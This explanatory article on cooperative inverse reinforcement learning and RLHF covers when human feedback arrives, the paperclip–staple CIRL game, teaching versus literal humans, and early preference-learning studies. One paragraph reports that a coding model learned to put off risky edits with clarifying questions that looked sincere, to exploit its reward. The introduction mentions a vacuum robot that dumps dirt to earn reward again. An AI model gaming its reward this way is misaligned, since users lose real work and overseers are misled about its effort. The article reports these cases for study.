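# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and human feedback given before a task ends

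## What a trajectory is and how human feedback reaches a model

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working together on a task whose goal only the person knows. The machine starts out unsure of the goal and gets evidence about it from what the person does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed CIRL as a formal statement of the value alignment problem, the problem of how to get a machine to pursue what people want when they are bad at writing it down. In a textbook example they repeat, a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, so the robot's best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

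Developers of language models mostly use another method to learn from human preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate examples of behaviour, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In CIRL the person can act while the machine is still working, whereas in RLHF people usually judge finished work. This timing matters when an assistant books a hotel, because an objection to the hotel can change the booking only if it arrives before the assistant has paid for the room.

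### One run of a task

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, using numerical rewards to signal success. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to book three days in Lisbon, and the assistant does it in ten steps. It searches for flights (1), picks one (2), holds a seat (3), searches for hotels (4), picks one (5), reserves a room (6), arranges a transfer from the airport (7), enters the dates in the traveller's calendar (8), pays (9) and sends the itinerary (10).

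The *state* is the situation at a given step, including everything that affects what can happen next. Before step 5, it includes the seat on hold, the list of hotels and the money left. An *action* is what the assistant does in that state. Its *policy* is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. For a language model, the policy is the network, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how it behaves. A *reward* is a number that scores an action in a state.

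The *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one run, here from the request to the itinerary. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses *segment* for an unbroken stretch within a trajectory, such as the hotel steps, 4 to 6. A trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards, and the aim of training is a policy with the highest expected return. Later rewards often count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, 10 points earned at step 10 are worth about 3.9 points at step 1 (10 × 0.9⁹).

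Many steps may earn no reward. *SAPO* (2026), a paper on training language agents, describes feedback in such tasks as "often sparse and delayed", with a reward that arrives when the episode is complete. In the trip example, steps 1 to 9 would then earn zero, and step 10 would bring one score for the whole trip. If that score is poor, the assistant has no direct sign that the hotel at step 5 was the cause. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

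The mathematics does not fix the size of a step, so the designer chooses it. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) show how much this choice has varied. In conventional preference-based training of a language model, an episode consists of one prompt and one response, so the whole trajectory is a single step. For agents that use tools, they use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent acts in steps while part of the state is hidden from it. The booking assistant's task is a POMDP because the assistant cannot see which rooms other customers are about to take.

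Whether feedback comes "before the trajectory ends" depends on where the designer decides the trajectory ends. If the traveller and the assistant exchange five messages each, one designer may count five trajectories of one step, and another may count the same conversation as a single trajectory of five steps. A complaint after the assistant's second message comes after the trajectory it concerns has ended under the first scheme, but during the trajectory under the second.

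### Three ways to learn what a person wants

Suppose the traveller would pay more to avoid a dawn flight but has not said so. The hidden quantity that determines what she wants is called the reward parameters, written θ. Here, θ is how much she would pay for a night's sleep. The assistant's *belief* is its probability distribution over the possible values of θ.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers from behaviour the reward that would explain it. If the traveller's last twenty bookings all left after ten in the morning, and several were not the cheapest, an assistant with access to them could infer that she values sleep above money. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in using IRL alone to align a machine with a person. The first is that a robot that watches someone fetch coffee could end up seeking coffee for itself, which is easily fixed by giving the robot the fixed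 objective of maximising the human's reward. The second is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person does the task efficiently, but making coffee efficiently in front of a silent robot is a poor way to teach it. A good teacher would explain the steps, show where the spare supplies are, and let the robot try. Behaviour can also have several explanations (the late departures might be due to a school run), and Kaufmann and colleagues note that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

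In RLHF, people judge the machine's behaviour, so they need not be able to do the task themselves. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a language model that can follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. For the trip, an annotator, who need not be the traveller, might read two itineraries for the same request and pick the better one. Lambert now treats RLHF as one part of post-training, alongside imitation of written examples and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify.

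The delay in RLHF is deliberate. Kaufmann and colleagues restrict their survey to methods in which the agent does not have to wait for feedback and the human need not always be present, which they think is key to making the method practical. A person who scored every action live would have an enormous amount of work, hold up training, and struggle to score consistently. They call RLHF "interactive" and "online" in the sense that feedback keeps arriving throughout training, though each judgement may concern a run that ended long ago. However, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) argues that comparing or rating whole outputs is hard for non-experts in software development, and instead trains the agent on feedback collected during the interaction.

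CIRL treats the person and the machine as two players in a game with one shared reward, whose parameters θ only the person knows at the start. At each step, both see the state and choose an action, and each then sees what the other did. If the assistant picks a dawn flight at step 2, the traveller can reject it, and the assistant can revise its belief about θ before it holds a seat. The assistant might also ask first. Because both players gain from a good trip, they have reason to teach and learn without either being added as a separate goal. The assistant's belief can change during the run while the network's weights stay fixed.

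### Three things that "fine-grained feedback" can mean

People use the phrase "fine-grained feedback" for at least three different quantities, and confusing them leads to mistakes in arguments about CIRL and RLHF. The *interaction interval* is the number of steps the agent takes between two chances for the human to act. The *label span* is the amount of behaviour that one human judgement covers. The third quantity is how often a *weight update*, a lasting change to the trained network, happens. On the Lisbon trip, any one of these can be fine-grained while the other two are coarse.

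| Arrangement | Interaction interval | Label span | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller can object at every step; the company keeps only her star rating for the whole trip | 1 step | 10 steps | Twice a year |
| The assistant works alone; an annotator later marks each step as good or bad | 10 steps | 1 step | Twice a year |
| The assistant works alone; the traveller rates the whole trip, and the company pools ratings from all its customers | 10 steps | 10 steps | Every few hours |

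Only the first arrangement can improve this trip. But the company discards her objections, so the next customer may get the same dawn flight. The second does nothing for the traveller and gives the best information for training, but it has a drawback. Kaufmann and colleagues note that labels on single steps are much easier to learn from but tedious to give, while labels on whole episodes give the judge more context but leave the credit assignment problem unsolved. They mention a compromise that asks about single steps but batches the questions from one episode, so that the judge still sees the context. The third arrangement changes the network quickly, based on very coarse evidence.

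Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports how many actions Claude Code, the company's programming agent, takes between user messages. It covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each message set off around 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100, and a typical session had about four such turns. The average was about eight actions when the user made most of the decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when Claude made most of the decisions about what to do. Messages from people whom Anthropic rated as experts in the task set off about 12 actions, against five for novices, and the experts' sessions succeeded more often, so a longer gap between messages doesn't necessarily mean the user is careless.

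These figures count how often people sent a message, but the interaction interval depends on how often they could act. Users can also interrupt the agent partway through. According to dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a report on an earlier Anthropic study, experienced users let the agent work for long periods without approving each step but interrupt it more often during complex tasks. Ten actions is therefore best read as an upper limit on the typical interval.

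Even very fast weight updates come too late to help with most of the tasks that prompted the feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, turns users' responses to its coding model Composer into rewards and ships new weights as often as every five hours. For Tab, a model that suggests code as the user types, Cursor reports that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. Composer usually gets a user's response within an hour of suggesting an edit, so someone who complains about an edit will generally have finished with it before any new weights arrive. To help with the current task, the model has to use the complaint within the same session.

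Fast updates also let mistakes in the reward affect the model quickly. Composer once learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. To an observer, these questions would have looked like a sincere effort to learn what the user wanted. The team noticed the rate of edits falling and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours at a time. Users would then give feedback less often, but it would be "crisper" because they would be judging a complete outcome. In this report's terms, the interaction interval and the label span would both grow, but the company could keep updating the weights just as often.

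### Feedback before, during and after the task

In *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) survey systems in which people work alongside language-model agents, and classify the feedback in them by type, granularity and phase. Coarse feedback is a single assessment of an entire output, trajectory or outcome, while fine feedback addresses a part of it, such as a sentence, a block of code or an action. Coarse feedback is simple for the user to give but doesn't identify specific errors. Fine feedback is more precise but can take more effort. Standard RLHF uses coarse feedback, since people compare complete responses.

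Their phases are before, during and after the task. The traveller might set a limit of 600 euros at the start, reject a hotel at step 5, or leave a rating once the itinerary has arrived. Feedback before the task can prevent serious errors, provided the user knows what to specify. Feedback during the task lets the agent adapt, but requires timely notifications and an interface that responds quickly. Feedback after the task doesn't disturb anyone and is well suited to collecting training data, but it has no effect on the task just completed.

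The survey's granularity is the same thing as label span. Its phases are a rougher measure than the interaction interval, since one interruption at step 5 and a check at every step both count as "during". The survey discusses weight updates separately, in its section on how developers build these systems. Zou and colleagues write there that prompting methods give the agent a correction at run time but struggle to build up learning across sessions. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can make the lesson last, but they need more data and engineering or are harder to train stably. Zou and colleagues also criticize evaluations for lacking a standard measure of the human's workload. Without one, systems with a short interaction interval look better than they should, because the results include the traveller's better hotel but not the afternoon she spent watching all ten steps.

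CIRL bears most directly on the interaction interval, but the original paper can be read as requiring the human to interact before the trajectory ends, as merely permitting it, or as making it worthwhile only in some tasks. The general definition has the human choose an action at every step, which seems to require interaction. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) emphasizes this aspect, describing an agent that helps its teacher reach a goal while the teacher is still demonstrating it. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also count apprenticeship as a CIRL game, in which the human and the robot take turns in a learning phase and then the robot acts alone. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) treats apprenticeship as the original paper's focus. Even when the human can act at every step, the shared reward gives her a reason to speak up only if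 the improvement outweighs the effort. A traveller who would be happy with any hotel on the list has nothing to gain by interrupting at step 5.

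## The original game: a human signals and a robot makes paperclips and staples

In the smallest example that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot sees what she made and then makes 90 or 100 more. The human knows how much she values paperclips relative to staples, but the robot has to infer this from her two items. The game can be solved by hand, and the solution shows when a human has a reason to send a signal and when one signal is enough.

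### The parts of the game and the order of play

A CIRL game is a tuple (a fixed list of parts), M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. The superscripts H and R stand for the human and the robot.

| Part | Meaning | In the office-supplies game |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | How many paperclips and staples the human owns, and the round number |
| Aᴴ | The human's actions | Make 2 staples, 1 of each, or 2 paperclips |
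| Aᴿ | The robot's actions | Make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
| T(s′ \| s, aᴴ, aᴿ) | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | The new items join the stock and the round number goes up by one |
| Θ | The possible values of the reward parameters θ | Every number from 0 to 1 |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | The reward that both players share | θ for each new paperclip, 1 − θ for each new staple |
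| P₀(s₀, θ) | The probability of each starting state and θ | Nothing in stock, every θ equally likely |
| γ | The discount factor | 1, so later rewards count in full |

A game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ, which stays the same for the whole game. At each step, both players choose an action at the same time, both receive the reward, and T determines the next state.

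The robot "receives" the reward without seeing its value. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) points out that the robot may be unsure how much reward it has produced even at the end of the episode. In the office game, seeing a single reward value would reveal θ. For example, a robot that learned that two staples had earned 1.02 could solve 2(1 − θ) = 1.02 and get θ = 0.49.

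The human and the robot choose their actions simultaneously, so the robot can use the human's action only from the next step on. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described the game more loosely as turn-taking, with the person going first. The office game fits both descriptions because the robot's action in the first round and the human's in the second have no effect.

### Why the robot's belief is enough

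In general, each player's policy can depend on everything that player has seen. The optimal pair of policies maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. Finding this pair looks hard, because when actors share a goal but see different things, each may have to reason about what the others have seen and what they believe about everyone else. General algorithms for such problems take doubly exponential time.

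CIRL games avoid most of this because the players differ in only one piece of information, θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrow a technique from control theory. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) illustrates it with two controllers. Both see a shared bit, and each also sees a private bit and outputs a bit. With four possible inputs, each controller has 16 possible strategies, so a brute-force search must compare 256 pairs. Suppose instead that a coordinator sees only the shared bit and gives each controller a rule for turning its private bit into an output. Each controller has four possible rules, which makes 16 pairs of rules for each value of the shared bit. The coordinator has to evaluate only 32 pairs in total, and the best strategy it finds is as good as the best of the 256.

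In a CIRL game, the coordinator sees the states and all past actions, just as the robot does. At each step, it gives the robot an action and the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. The human applies the rule to the θ she knows. The coordinator is then the only decision-maker, and it acts in steps without seeing θ, so the problem is a POMDP. It has |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of a world state and a θ.

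Suppose the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips if it is higher. A robot that sees two staples can rule out every θ above 1/3, and its belief becomes uniform between 0 and 1/3. The earlier history no longer matters, because the current state and the robot's belief together determine the odds of everything that can still happen. So there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's depends only on the state and its belief, and the human's depends only on the state, that belief and θ. Once only the robot is left to act, it should act as if θ were the mean of its belief. Here the mean is 1/6, so the robot should make 90 staples, for an expected reward of 75.

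A reviewer for NIPS (2016), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, called the proof of this reduction "either wrong or not clear enough". The reviewer objected that the robot cannot stand in for the coordinator, because the coordinator also issues a rule for the human. But the robot can work out the coordinator's full instructions from what it has seen and carry out only its own part. The human can do the same with her part, so the result still holds.

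The reduction makes the problem easier, but it is still hard. If θ can take 101 values (0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on) and the human has three actions, the coordinator must choose among 3¹⁰¹ rules, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how the number of rules grows and offers a faster method. Real players also have no coordinator. The optimal pair is the best the two could do if they agreed on everything before the human saw θ, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a person to follow her half of the agreement.

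### Solving the office-supplies game

A human who considers only the two items she makes herself values two staples at 2(1 − θ), two paperclips at 2θ, and one of each at 1. She makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips whenever it is above 0.5. One of each is equally good only when θ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this behaviour *demonstration by expert*, and ordinary IRL assumes it. A robot that expects this behaviour responds to two staples by making 90 staples, to two paperclips by making 90 paperclips, and to one of each by making 50 of each.

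Now suppose the human knows how the robot will respond. Her choice is really between 92 staples, 51 of each and 92 paperclips, which are worth 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ. She is indifferent between the staples and the mixture when

92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446.

By the same reasoning, she is indifferent between the mixture and the paperclips at θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554. Between these two values, she should make one of each.

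At θ = 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples would be worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so she gives up 0.02 of immediate reward by making one of each. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 staples, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9, while one of each leads it to make 50 of each, worth 50. Her choice therefore adds 4.1 to the value of the robot's output and 4.08 to the total reward. She is now teaching the robot, although the reward function has no term for teaching.

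The robot's three responses are still best once it knows that she does this. The mean of its belief is then about 0.22 after two staples, 0.5 after one of each and 0.78 after two paperclips. Each player's policy is therefore a best response to the other's.

Teaching helps here because the robot can make 100 items if it makes both kinds but only 90 if it makes one, so a human who is nearly indifferent between paperclips and staples wants a mixture. Another NIPS reviewer asked whether the result depended on the human and the robot having different abilities. In this example it does, because if the robot, like the human, could make only two items, a mixture would never be worth more than two of the better kind, and the human would gain nothing by changing her demonstration.

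### What a second signal would add

If the robot knew θ, it would switch from making 90 staples to 50 of each item when 90(1 − θ) = 50, at θ = 4/9 ≈ 0.444. The human's own threshold, 41/92, is only 1/828 higher, or about 0.0012. The robot's choice differs from the one it would make if it knew θ only when θ is between 4/9 and 41/92 or between 51/92 and 5/9.

The average total reward, with every θ equally likely, shows how little is left to gain:

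| What the robot finds out before it acts | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.50 |
| What the human makes when she thinks only of her own items | 69.00 |
| What the human makes when she also thinks of the robot's response | 69.27 |
| The exact value of θ, at no cost | 69.28 |

The human's first signal is worth 17.5, even if she sends it without meaning to. Teaching adds about 0.27. A longer conversation could add at most about 0.006 on average, and no more than 0.11 for any θ. Part of this gain comes from the human's own production, since at θ = 0.49 she could go back to making two staples if she had another way to tell the robot what to do.

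One signal is so useful because the robot has only three actions and the human has three ways to tell it which one to take. The robot may still be very unsure about θ afterwards. After a signal of two staples, it believes only that θ is between 0 and 0.446, but making 90 staples is the right response to almost every value in that range. More interaction helps only if it could change the robot's action. If the robot could make any mixture, and the best mixture shifted with every small change in θ, a choice of three signals would leave much more to gain from further interaction.

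Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that computing the optimal pair is useful mainly for finding the limits of communication. If even a perfectly coordinated robot would be unsure about part of the human's objective, the designer knows that the robot needs more interaction or more information before it starts work.

### Instructive demonstrations on a grid

The paper's experiment applies the same idea to longer demonstrations. For the first half of the available time, a human steers a robot around a two-dimensional grid while the robot makes no decisions and only observes. The robot then starts again from a random square and chooses its own moves for the second half. The human and the robot use the same moves (north, south, east and west), so a difference in ability cannot be the reason for teaching here.

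The reward at each square of the grid is a weighted sum of features, each of which measures how close the square is to a particular point on the map. Both players know where the points are, but only the human knows the weights, which make up θ and can be negative. The robot uses a standard form of IRL to infer the weights from the path it has seen.

The "human" in this experiment was a program with two possible policies. The expert policy collected as much reward as it could during the demonstration. The instructive policy chose the path τ that maximised

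φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) is the amount of each feature that the path collects, so the term before the minus sign is the reward along the path. φ_θ is the amount of each feature that the robot would expect someone with those weights to collect on average. The other term therefore penalizes a path that would give the robot the wrong impression, and η sets how much that penalty counts. In the paper's illustrated example, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, which taught the robot little beyond where the peak was. The instructive path visited both good areas.

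Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the policies on 500 randomly drawn sets of weights, with either 3 or 10 features. Their main measure was regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its inferred weights instead of the true ones. With 3 features, average regret was 11.3 after expert demonstrations and 0.2 after instructive ones. With 10 features, it was 16.1 and 4.3. The instructive policy also did better on two measures of how accurately the robot had inferred the reward. With 10 features, though, one of these, the distance between the inferred and true rewards, fell only from 15.3 to 13.3, so the robot could act much better without knowing θ much better, as in the office game.

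A follow-up experiment varied λ, a setting for how rational the robot expects the human to be. At λ = 0, the robot treats her path as random and learns nothing from it. At very high values, it assumes that she always takes the best possible path. Many different weights share the same best path, so she can't show which of them are hers. Regret was lowest at intermediate values, where the robot allows for some imperfection and so gives the human more ways to show her weights.

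The size of the advantage may be partly due to the experiment's design. One reviewer asked whether it arose because the robot saw only one demonstration, which does make the choice of path unusually important. Another wanted evidence from real data, and the paper has none. The experiment shows that a demonstrator who knows exactly how the robot learns can teach it far better than one who ignores how it learns, but it doesn't show whether people teach this way.

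### When the robot misreads the human

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations meant to teach the robot. A robot might then do better to assume that it is being taught. Milli and Dragan asked what happens if this assumption is wrong in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019). They distinguished a literal human, who simply pursues her goal, from a pedagogic one, who chooses actions to inform the robot.

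Suppose the robot must learn whether it may walk on the grass, and the human walks on the pavement. A pedagogic human who was happy with walking on grass would have deliberately walked on it, so a robot that expects teaching will infer that grass is forbidden. But a literal human might have taken the pavement by chance, and then the robot has inferred far too much from her path. If the robot instead takes a pedagogic human to be literal, it learns too little.

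Milli and Dragan prove that reading too much into the human's behaviour is never the better of the two mistakes. Let H₀ be the literal human and R₀ the robot's best response to her. Let H₁ be a human who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and R₁ the best response to H₁. If U is the payoff they share, then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The inequalities hold because, by definition, R₁ is the best response to H₁, H₁ improves on H₀ when the robot is R₀, and R₀ is the best response to H₀. The last pairing, a literal human with a robot that expects a teacher, is the worst. In the office game this mistake does no harm, because R₀ and R₁ respond in the same way to all three signals.

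Milli and Dragan then tested the robots on demonstrations that other researchers had collected from 60 people. Participants crossed a grid with three colours of tile, each of which could be safe or cost two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own path. Others knew that a learner would see their path and that they would also be paid for the learner's score. As the proof predicts, the robot that expected teaching did worse with literal participants than the literal robot did with participants who were teaching. More surprisingly, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the other robot with participants who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. Milli and Dragan found evidence for one explanation, that people vary in how much they teach, which makes a robot that expects teaching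 less accurate.

Researchers still disagree about how far to rely on teaching. According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), later researchers have objected that people will not always follow their half of an optimal pair of policies, so they have looked for the robot's best policy given a model of how people actually respond. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) defends robots that treat actions as deliberate signals, arguing that they respond more to human cues, even when their model of the human is inaccurate, and so give the human more control over the outcome. The two positions are compatible, because Milli and Dragan measured how accurately the robot inferred the reward, and a robot can respond strongly to a cue and still misread it. Such a mistake is much less harmful if the human can act again.

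All of this work gives the robot some model of the human to start from. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) instead studies players who have to develop a shared code through repeated play. Each round has one signal and one response, like the office game, but θ can change between rounds, and the assistant sees the reward after it responds. The paper gives the first efficient algorithms with a performance guarantee. Over many rounds, the players earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that shrinks towards zero. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in every such game unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. This limit applies to the worst case, and the office game is much easier, but it shows that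 a shared goal is not enough for two players to understand each other quickly.

### Whether the definition requires interaction

The definition gives the human a move at every step, and other passages in the paper also suggest that interaction is essential. The paper says value alignment should be a "cooperative and interactive" process, and it gives the example of a robot that asks what a button on the coffee machine does.

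But the definition of a CIRL game doesn't restrict what the human's actions can be. "Do nothing" can be one of them, and in the grid experiment each player does nothing during the other's turn. A game in which the human could only do nothing would still be a CIRL game, and in the office version the robot would then make 50 paperclips and 50 staples. The definition therefore allows interaction throughout a run but doesn't require it to be informative or frequent.

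The apprenticeship game has a learning phase, followed by a deployment phase in which the robot acts alone. Both of the paper's worked examples have this form. In both, the robot contributes nothing until the human has finished, and it never asks a question. The human cannot object once the robot has started making its 90 staples. Her input comes before the trajectory ends only if the trajectory includes her demonstration. If a designer counts the deployment as a separate trajectory, the human has no input during it.

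Still, choosing not to act is different from being unable to act. Suppose the human could stop the robot after its first ten staples, and the robot knows she would do so if θ were above 0.6. If she lets it continue, the robot can rule out those values. If she had gone home and couldn't stop it, the robot would learn nothing from her inaction.

A robot can also act at every step without learning at every step. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, a human walks through a maze while a learner unlocks doors for her, so both act throughout. But the learner commits to a policy before each episode and uses its observations only to choose a policy for the next one, so the human's behaviour can improve the learner's policy for later mazes but not for the one she is in. In CIRL, the robot can respond sooner because its policy can depend on everything that has happened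 so far in the game.

A CIRL game might have an optimal solution in which the human tells the robot her whole reward function at the start. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hadfield-Menell for AXRP, suggested that a human with a keyboard could type it out and leave the rest to the robot. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes the same observation and treats it as a sign that CIRL leaves out something important. A user who knew her own reward function could give it directly to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, but people are usually not aware of all their preferences.

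Hadfield-Menell agreed that typing out the reward function would be a solution, but called it "incredibly brittle". When a robot infers a human's goals from her best attempt at solving a maze, her mistakes do limited damage because her actions still relate to her goals. An arbitrary code lacks that protection. For example, the human in the office game might signal by pressing a red or blue button that makes nothing, instead of making two items herself. If she presses red to ask for staples when θ = 0.1 and the robot takes red to mean staples, it makes 90 of them, worth 81. If it takes red to mean paperclips, its 90 items are worth 9. The robot could be completely certain in either case, so it would have no reason to check. The human would notice the mistake at the first paperclip, but she couldn't stop the other 89 because the game allows only one signal and one response.

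## Learning from comparisons of behaviour already produced

In the office game, the human sends her signal before the robot makes anything that counts. In RLHF, the machine acts first and people then judge what it has done. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this method up to deep neural networks and described it as an instance of CIRL in which the human can only state preferences. The description fits if all of training counts as one long game, in which the human has a move in every round of training but none during the task itself.

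### From comparisons to a reward

The procedure is a loop. A policy attempts the task, and the system records its behaviour and shows pairs of recordings to a person, who chooses the better one in each pair. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy so that it scores higher on the reward model, and the new policy produces the next recordings. In the 2017 version these steps run at the same time, so the policy keeps training while people compare recordings.

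The person never gives a number, so the reward model has to turn choices into rewards. Lambert notes that most preference training of language models does this with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each recording a hidden score and makes the choice depend on the difference between the scores. If A and B are two recordings, and r̂ is the reward that the model predicts for a step, then

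P(person prefers A) = exp(Σ r̂ over A) / [exp(Σ r̂ over A) + exp(Σ r̂ over B)].

Suppose each recording has three steps. The reward model gives 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6 to the steps in A, and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to those in B. The totals are 2 and 1, so the predicted probability that the person prefers A is e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Adding 5 to both totals would not change this probability, because it depends only on the difference between them.

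The loss that training minimises is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. It is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. Training pushes the two totals harder when the choice is more surprising. The push is 0.27 towards A in the first case and 0.73 towards B in the second. Every step in a recording gets the same push because the formula uses only the sum, so one comparison can't show which step made B better. The reward model can separate good steps from bad ones only because those steps turn up in many different recordings.

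People also make mistakes, even when one recording is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This assumption lowers the predicted probability in the example from 0.73 to 0.71 and keeps a single wrong answer from having too much influence.

### Short clips of simulated robots and video games

The 2017 experiments used eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari video games. The policy never received the score. Contractors compared pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds each, and usually answered in three to five seconds. They had a short guide for each task and an instruction to judge only what they saw in the clips. For a one-legged hopping robot, the guide was to prefer the clip in which the robot moved further right, and to break ties by height.

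With 700 human comparisons per robotics task, the policies came close to those that ordinary reinforcement learning produced from the true reward. Each game took 5,500 comparisons, and the results varied more. In the driving game Enduro, the policy trained on human feedback beat one that a standard algorithm trained on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. In Q*bert, the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Christiano and colleagues also taught the hopping robot to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward function, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

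The label span in these experiments was very small. An Atari clip covered 25 steps of a training run that lasted 50 million. The researchers also hid the end of each game from the agent, so the whole run appeared to it as one continuous episode. RLHF can therefore use judgements that each cover a tiny part of a trajectory.

On the robotics tasks, comparing single frames instead of clips would have taken many more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which viewing time grew in proportion to clip length.

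The clips were short enough that a person could easily judge one while the run it came from was still going on, but the judgement went into the reward model's training data. The policy observed only the game, so a person's choice could affect it only by later changing its weights. Unlike a CIRL robot, which can respond at the next step, this agent would keep making a move that people disliked until training had made it less likely.

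The system used a rough method to choose its questions. It trained three reward models on different samples of the data and showed people the pairs of clips on which the three disagreed most. This resembles a robot that asks when it is unsure about θ, but the answers were meant to improve the reward model in general, regardless of what the agent was about to do next. In some tasks this method worked worse than choosing questions at random.

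### Whole responses from language models

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the same loop to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They first trained the model to imitate answers that people had written to about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons and is much quicker than judging each pair separately. The researchers then trained the policy on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. For each prompt, the policy wrote a response, the reward model gave it a single score, and the episode ended. A penalty kept the policy from drifting too far from the imitation-trained model.

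Labellers preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so even a perfect reward model would often have failed to predict an individual labeller's choice.

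When people compare conversations, they usually compare two versions of the last message only. If a traveller and an assistant have exchanged four messages about Lisbon, the annotator sees those four messages followed by two different replies. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) calls this the simplest way to turn a dialogue into a single-turn task, and attributes the difficulty models had in planning long conversations to single-turn training. *Dialogue Action Tokens* (2024) states that training with human feedback during a conversation is generally not possible.

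Anthropic's early assistant came closer to doing so. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two replies at every turn. The worker picked one, and the conversation continued from it, which gave about four comparisons per conversation. The worker could therefore steer the chat after every message, and the model could respond to whatever the worker wrote next. But each reply was complete before anyone judged it, and the judgement reached the model only through training, which happened about once a week in the last phase of the project.

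Bai and colleagues also checked whether the scores predicted people's preferences at the rates the Bradley–Terry formula implies. For reward models that they trained only on helpfulness data, the predicted probabilities closely matched the workers' choices. If one reply scored one point higher than another, people preferred it about 73% of the time, as the formula predicts. The match held for the kinds of reply the workers had judged but broke down when training pushed the policy towards much higher scores.

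Judging single replies also leaves out what a reply makes possible later. If the assistant asks whether the traveller minds a dawn flight, the benefit comes two messages later, when it books a better flight. The InstructGPT labellers were also judging replies to customers' prompts, so they had to infer what each customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues told them to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, which is when a CIRL assistant would gain the most from asking.

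*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) instead has the judge compare two whole conversations, on the grounds that only the full conversation shows whether it reached its goal. An early question can then get credit for the better ending. But each label now covers the entire conversation, so it is harder to tell which message deserves the credit.

### One bad step in ten

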